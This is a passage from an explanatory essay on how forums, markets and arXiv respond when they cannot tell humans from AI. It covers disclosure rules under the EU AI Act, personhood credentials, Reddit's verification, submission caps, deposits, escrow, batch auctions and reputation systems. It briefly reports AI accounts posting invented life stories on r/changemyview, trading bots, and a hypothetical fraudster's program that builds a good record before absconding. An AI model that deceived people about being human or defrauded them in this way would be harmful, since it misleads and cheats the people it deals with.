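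Many people were therefore still trading in a market known to contain bots. They may have stayed because they didn't suspect the bots, because they expected to profit anyway, or because they enjoy gambling. The study did not include a survey of their reasons. The link with graduation also does not establish that people made the tokens succeed, since traders may have been drawn to tokens that were already rising.

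Trading has also grown quickly on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that daily volume in Polymarket's contracts on short-term cryptocurrency prices rose from a few million dollars in October 2025 to between $30 million and $40 million by March 2026, helped by a new five-minute contract. But volume is a poor measure of whether people stayed. In the *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), the top 1% of addresses that post offers for others to accept made up 84.1% of the volume on that side of the market. We would expect such concentration if automated traders supplied most of the offers, but it doesn't show how many automated traders there are. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people are trading either, because, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out, one person may use several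 accounts and several people may share one.

A market like this could lose many of its human traders while its volume kept rising. They would be more likely to leave because of losses than suspicion, since someone who keeps losing money to faster programs may quit without ever wondering whether they were trading against bots. The Pump.fun data could help measure how often this happens. Researchers could compare how long people who trade through the website stay after buying tokens with many or few bots, accounting for their losses. If people with similar losses left sooner after trading among many bots, suspicion would be one possible explanation, which a survey of their beliefs could test.

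## What institutions can do when identity cannot be verified

A forum or market can't find out who is human by asking, because a program can answer yes. It can still require programs to identify themselves, ask people to prove they are real, limit how much anyone can submit, or adopt rules that work whether participants are humans or programs.

### Disclosure

The AI Act has required disclosure since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI. A separate duty requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and systems already on the market had until December 2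 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Act prescribes no wording. In its full guidelines, the European Commission (2026) lets providers use any clear method of stating that the counterpart is not human. "You are interacting with an AI system" is acceptable, but calling the system an "assistant" or including a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. One prominent notice is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks.

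Providers can therefore decide how else to describe the machine. In the auction experiment by Ferraz and Houf, calling an opponent "an AI" had no detectable effect on prices, but describing it as trained to play optimally lowered them. A company could presumably choose whichever true description made people bid or bargain in its favor. Requiring a standard sentence would remove that choice, but the Commission only recommends standard labels.

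AI agents that negotiate or buy things must disclose that they are artificial and whom they act for. Disclosing whom they act for may be more useful, because it gives the other side someone to hold responsible.

The duty has gaps. Someone who reviews a chatbot's counteroffer and sends it personally doesn't have to label it. The Act doesn't require platforms that only host other people's content to label it, though the European Commission encourages them to keep existing labels. An order on an anonymous stock exchange probably doesn't count as interaction, which the Commission defines as having a "genuine conversational or responsive character".

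Even where the duty applies, it reveals only the machines whose owners obey it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 accounts on a marketplace are AI, and 150 of those carry a label. Of the 850 accounts without a label, 50 are AI, so the chance that an unlabeled account is a machine falls from 20% to about 6%. If a is the share of accounts that are AI and d is the share of those that disclose it, then

P(AI | no label) = a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

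Buyers are right to feel safer with an unlabeled account if they want to avoid machines, but not if they want to avoid fraud. Suppose 200 of a market's 1,000 accounts are machines, and swindlers run 10 of them without labels. Labeling the other 190 raises the chance that an unlabeled account is a swindler's machine from 1% to about 1.2%. It also makes unlabeled accounts look much more likely to be human, so buyers who assume that humans are honest become easier to cheat.

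There is little evidence on whether people react this way. In the Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, labeling the AI-like profiles did not make the unlabeled ones look more trustworthy, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

Disclosure also puts honest operators at a disadvantage, because people cooperate less with a declared machine and buy less from it. The larger this disadvantage, the more a competitor gains by omitting the label. Experience can reverse it, as it did for the generous bots in the partner-selection game, but only if people keep dealing with labeled machines long enough to learn how they behave.

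### Proof of personhood

A *personhood credential* lets someone prove, without giving a name, that they are a real person who has registered only once. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out two requirements in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, should be able to link a person's activity on different sites.

One way to build such a credential starts with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that an applicant is a person and has not enrolled before. It might look at a passport or scan an iris. The applicant's phone creates a long secret number and sends the issuer a scrambled version, which the issuer adds to a public list. When the person later joins a forum, the phone produces a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a calculation that convinces the forum that the phone holds the secret behind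 one of the entries on the list, without revealing which one. The phone also computes a code from the secret and the forum's name:

code = H(secret, forum name)

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and the proof shows that the phone used the same secret for the code. A person always gets the same code on the same forum, so the forum can spot a second account or a banned member who returns. The person's code is different on another forum, so the two forums can't match members by comparing codes.

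The limit of one credential applies to each issuer separately. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, one person could open three accounts.

Reddit adopted a weaker check. On March 25, 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", it announced an "App" label for permitted automated accounts and human verification for suspicious ones, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Reddit may require an account that shows signs of automation to confirm that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it fails, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day. According to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026), the warning signs include unusually fast posting, and people can verify themselves with a passkey (a login that a phone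 or security key stores), Face ID or World ID, the credential sold by World.

Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, described Face ID and Touch ID as the most lightweight verification methods because they require a human presence. But one person can unlock a phone for many accounts. Unless Reddit limits how many accounts each person can verify, these checks make a bot farm more tedious to run but don't stop its owner from using many accounts.

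Such a check may be mainly useful for protecting people who are wrongly flagged, and less useful for stopping determined bot owners. Suppose Reddit's software were no better than the illustrative reader, who flags 35 machines and 285 people for every 1,000 accounts when 5% of them are AI. If Reddit banned everyone flagged, it would mostly ban people. If it instead gave flagged accounts a check that 98% of people could pass, only about 6 of the 285 people would lose access. But if the owners of half the flagged machines touched the sensor themselves, 17 or 18 of the 35 machines would also keep access.

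People can lend even a strong credential to someone else. A spammer who needs 1,000 accounts could pay 1,000 people $10 each to borrow their credentials. Spending $10,000 would ruin most spam businesses but might not deter someone trying to influence an election. People short of money are the most tempted to lend a credential, and they would lose access to the forum if it banned that credential.

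A verified person can also let an AI write everything. If the Zurich researchers had verified their accounts with their own faces, members of r/changemyview would still have read invented life stories. This matters little in an online vote, where the main worry is that one person votes many times, but a great deal in a support group, where members want advice from someone who has been through the same thing.

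### Badges, privacy and access

A visible badge for verified people would make everyone else look more suspicious. Suppose a forum has 900 people and 100 AI agents, and 600 of the people get a badge. AI agents now make up 100 of the 400 accounts without a badge, so the chance that an unbadged account is AI rises from 10% to 25%. The 300 people without badges, who may lack a suitable phone or object to being scanned, would face that extra suspicion.

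No experiments seem to have tested whether such badges restore trust or participation. The closest evidence is discouraging. In Ferraz and Houf's auctions, most participants guessed that they had faced an AI, although about half had faced a person and nothing they had read about their opponents was false. A technical check might be more convincing than a researcher's word. The human label still raised prices, so a badge may affect people even if they don't fully believe it. A platform could test the effect of badges by showing those of its verified members to a random half of its readers and comparing how often the two halves reply.

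The most obvious objection is privacy. Alexis Ohanian, who co-founded Reddit with Huffman, wrote on X that something had to be done about bots, but added, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors or even lurkers." In the announcement, Huffman promised that Reddit would check only whether an account has a human owner, without trying to learn who that owner is (Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026)). Face ID compares faces on the phone, so the site doesn't need to receive a picture.

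One Slashdot commenter wondered how long it would be before everyone had to verify. That is hard to predict, because a company can change its policy and governments can overrule it. Reddit would rather not use government ID, but acknowledges that age-verification laws in Britain, Australia and some American states may require it. A credential like the one Adler and colleagues propose relies less on promises, because its mathematics prevents sites from using it to link a person's accounts. People would still have to trust the issuer when they enroll, and a government that made the credential compulsory could exclude its critics by refusing to issue it to them.

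Some people have no passport, no smartphone, or no office nearby where they can enroll. A forum could include more of them by accepting credentials from several issuers that offer different methods, including in-person checks. But each additional issuer lets the same person collect another credential, which makes verification easier to abuse.

### Caps, vouching, fees and deposits

An institution can also limit how much each participant submits, without determining whether a person or an AI wrote it. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers per calendar month. It permits authors to use AI if they disclose it. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only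 the few people who far exceeded it. arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

Moderators at arXiv are volunteers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026).

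The cap covers all subjects and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits, according to a summary on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. Five colleagues who took turns submitting could post ten papers a month.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month for two years, which would have produced about 41,500 papers in October. They show no sign yet of slowing, but one month is too little to judge the cap by, especially since submissions also vary with the academic calendar.

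The total number of submissions may also be the wrong measure, because arXiv wanted the cap to distribute moderators' time fairly. If a few prolific authors send fewer weak papers while thousands of others each send one more, the total rises even though the worst burden has eased. Rejections, support tickets and waiting times would be more informative.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now lets volunteers' available time determine how much science enters the record. Avasthi argues that people who use AI to get from a question to a result in days are still doing human science, because they choose the questions and judge the results. Avasthi also disclosed that Claude had organized the post from a set of complaints and ideas, and that Avasthi had then revised it. A moderator would have trouble classifying that post as human or AI, and a cap makes the classification unnecessary.

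Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures. Moderators' time was already limited before the cap, and the fastest submitters were taking more than their share of it. Still, the cap treats a researcher with four papers the same way whether the papers are good or bad.

A cap on each account achieves little if accounts are free, since someone with 50 accounts could post 100 papers a month. Gault reports that in January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. Such *vouching* relies on what members know about each other outside the site. It keeps out capable people who don't know any members, and one careless member can admit many bad accounts. An institution can discourage carelessness by suspending members' right to vouch if the people they admitted misbehave, but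 members will then be even less willing to vouch for strangers.

Fees work by making high-volume posting expensive. At 5 cents per post, a person who posts 20 times a month pays $1, while a spammer who posts 100,000 times pays $5,000. But if each of the spammer's posts earns 10 cents, spamming is still profitable. A fee drives out whoever values posting least, which may be a person who has a helpful answer but earns nothing from posting it.

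A refundable deposit is fairer to honest participants only if they usually get it back, which depends on what they can lose it for. Suppose each comment requires a $5 deposit, which the poster loses if moderators decide that AI wrote the comment. If the moderators, like the illustrative reader, flag 70% of AI comments and 30% of human ones, an AI comment costs its owner $3.50 on average, and a human comment costs its author $1.50. Few casual comments are worth $1.50 to the people who write them, so many people would leave. Now suppose posters lose the deposit only for something that moderators can establish, such as linking to a fraudulent shop. If moderators catch 70% of such links and wrongly punish 2% of honest comments, a fraudulent comment still costs $3.50 on average, but an honest one costs only 10 cents.

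### Rules that work whoever takes part

The deposit works better in the second case because moderators judge the comment itself and don't have to guess who wrote it. Other rules use the same principle, and some can make suspicion irrelevant to a decision even if people remain suspicious.

The simplest option is *escrow*, in which the platform holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for something worth $130 to them. If they pay in advance, they gain $30 when the seller delivers and lose $100 when the seller doesn't, so buying makes sense only if the chance of delivery is above 77%. A buyer who expects 90% of human sellers and 50% of AI sellers to deliver will refuse if they think there is more than about a 33% chance that the seller is an AI. With escrow, a failed delivery means only some waiting and annoyance, perhaps equivalent to losing $2. Buying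 then makes sense if the chance of delivery is above about 6%, so the buyer would buy even from a seller they knew was an AI.

Escrow makes honest sellers wait for their money, and it works only when someone can tell whether the seller delivered. It is fairly easy to check that a parcel arrived but nearly impossible to check that advice was sincere. Escrow also does nothing to prevent unequal terms, which made up most of the AI penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found in group bargaining. Posting one price for every customer would prevent a seller from offering a suspected machine a worse deal, but it would also end bargaining.

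Institutions can also check the work instead of who produced it. arXiv suspends authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked output from a language model, such as citations to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, sets the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Although the rule mentions AI, a moderator can look up a citation without deciding who wrote the paper. Invented references also do the same harm when a person writes them.

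This rule protects people with an unusual writing style better than a rule against text that sounds like AI. But it requires a lot of checking, and a critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubts that arXiv can do it at scale. The cap is still needed because a machine-written paper can be trivial even if its references are accurate.

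AskHistorians already enforces some rules of this kind. According to Gilbert, its moderators remove jokes, bare links and short answers no matter who posted them. Their rule against public accusations spares people from having to argue that they are human, whether or not the accuser is right. But the moderators also enforce limits on AI use, and in doing so they sometimes ban real people by mistake.

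A *batch auction* reduces the advantage of speed on an exchange. Most exchanges match orders continuously during the day, so the first order at a given price usually trades first. Suppose news raises a share's value from $100 to $101 while a person is still offering one for $100. The fastest program buys it and gains the $1 difference. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them all at one price. Several programs that want the share must then outbid each other, which pushes the price toward $101, and the slow seller receives that higher price.

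The single price is set where the number of shares wanted equals the number offered. If three buyers bid $102, $101 and $99, and three sellers ask $98, $100 and $103, each for one share, then two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade at $100.50. All four trade at that price, no matter whose order arrived first.

Many exchanges already use similar auctions to set their opening and closing prices, so the mechanism is practical. It would help traders who fear that programs are faster than they are, but not those who fear that programs have better information. It might not prevent a bubble, since traders could still bid too much in the hope of reselling.

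Where people deal with the same accounts repeatedly, a reputation can replace guesses about identity. Suppose reliable sellers deliver 95% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. A reliable seller then has about a 60% chance of delivering ten times in a row, while an unreliable one has about a 0.1% chance. A buyer who sees ten deliveries in a row has good reason to trust the account, whether a person or a program runs it. The human candidates in the partner-selection game had no such records, so each had little to gain from being generous.

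Machines can exploit reputations too. A fraudster's program could build a good record by cheaply filling ten small orders, then disappear with a $500 payment, unless the platform limited order sizes to what the account's record justified. An account's owner can also replace a reliable model with a worse one overnight and keep the good record. A record attached to the person or company behind an agent would be harder to abuse, and the EU's requirement that agents reveal whom they act for could make such records possible.

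None of the experiments on suspicion covered so far compared these rules. The case for them rests on incentives and long experience with human strangers. Researchers could test escrow by having people play the trust game with and without it, against partners labeled human, AI or uncertain. If escrow works as the calculation suggests, the labels should matter much less when it is in place.

### How the four responses compare

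| Response | What the institution must know | Who bears the burden | Human reaction it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Which systems are AI, usually from their owners | Honest owners of AI agents | Doubt about a particular counterpart |
| Proof of personhood | That a person, ideally only one, is behind an account | People who can't or won't verify | False accusations; fear that most members are bots |
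| Caps, vouching, fees and deposits | How much each account submits, or who will answer for it | Prolific members, newcomers and people with little money | Giving up because machines crowd people out |
| Rules that ignore identity | Whether the goods, the work or the conduct meet a standard | Whoever does the checking, and sellers who wait for payment | Fear of being cheated or outpaced |

These reactions call for different remedies. Someone who fears that a seller will cheat needs escrow, and learning that the seller is human would help only a little. Disclosure and proof of personhood are more useful to someone who wants another person's company, which escrow can't provide, but neither can show that a person wrote the words.

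Caps and reputations work only if accounts are scarce, because otherwise a banned or discredited participant can return at once under a new name. A personhood credential could make accounts scarce without charging anyone or requiring newcomers to know a member. It would be useful for this even if the person behind each account let an AI do all the writing, because the cap and any bad record would still apply to that person.
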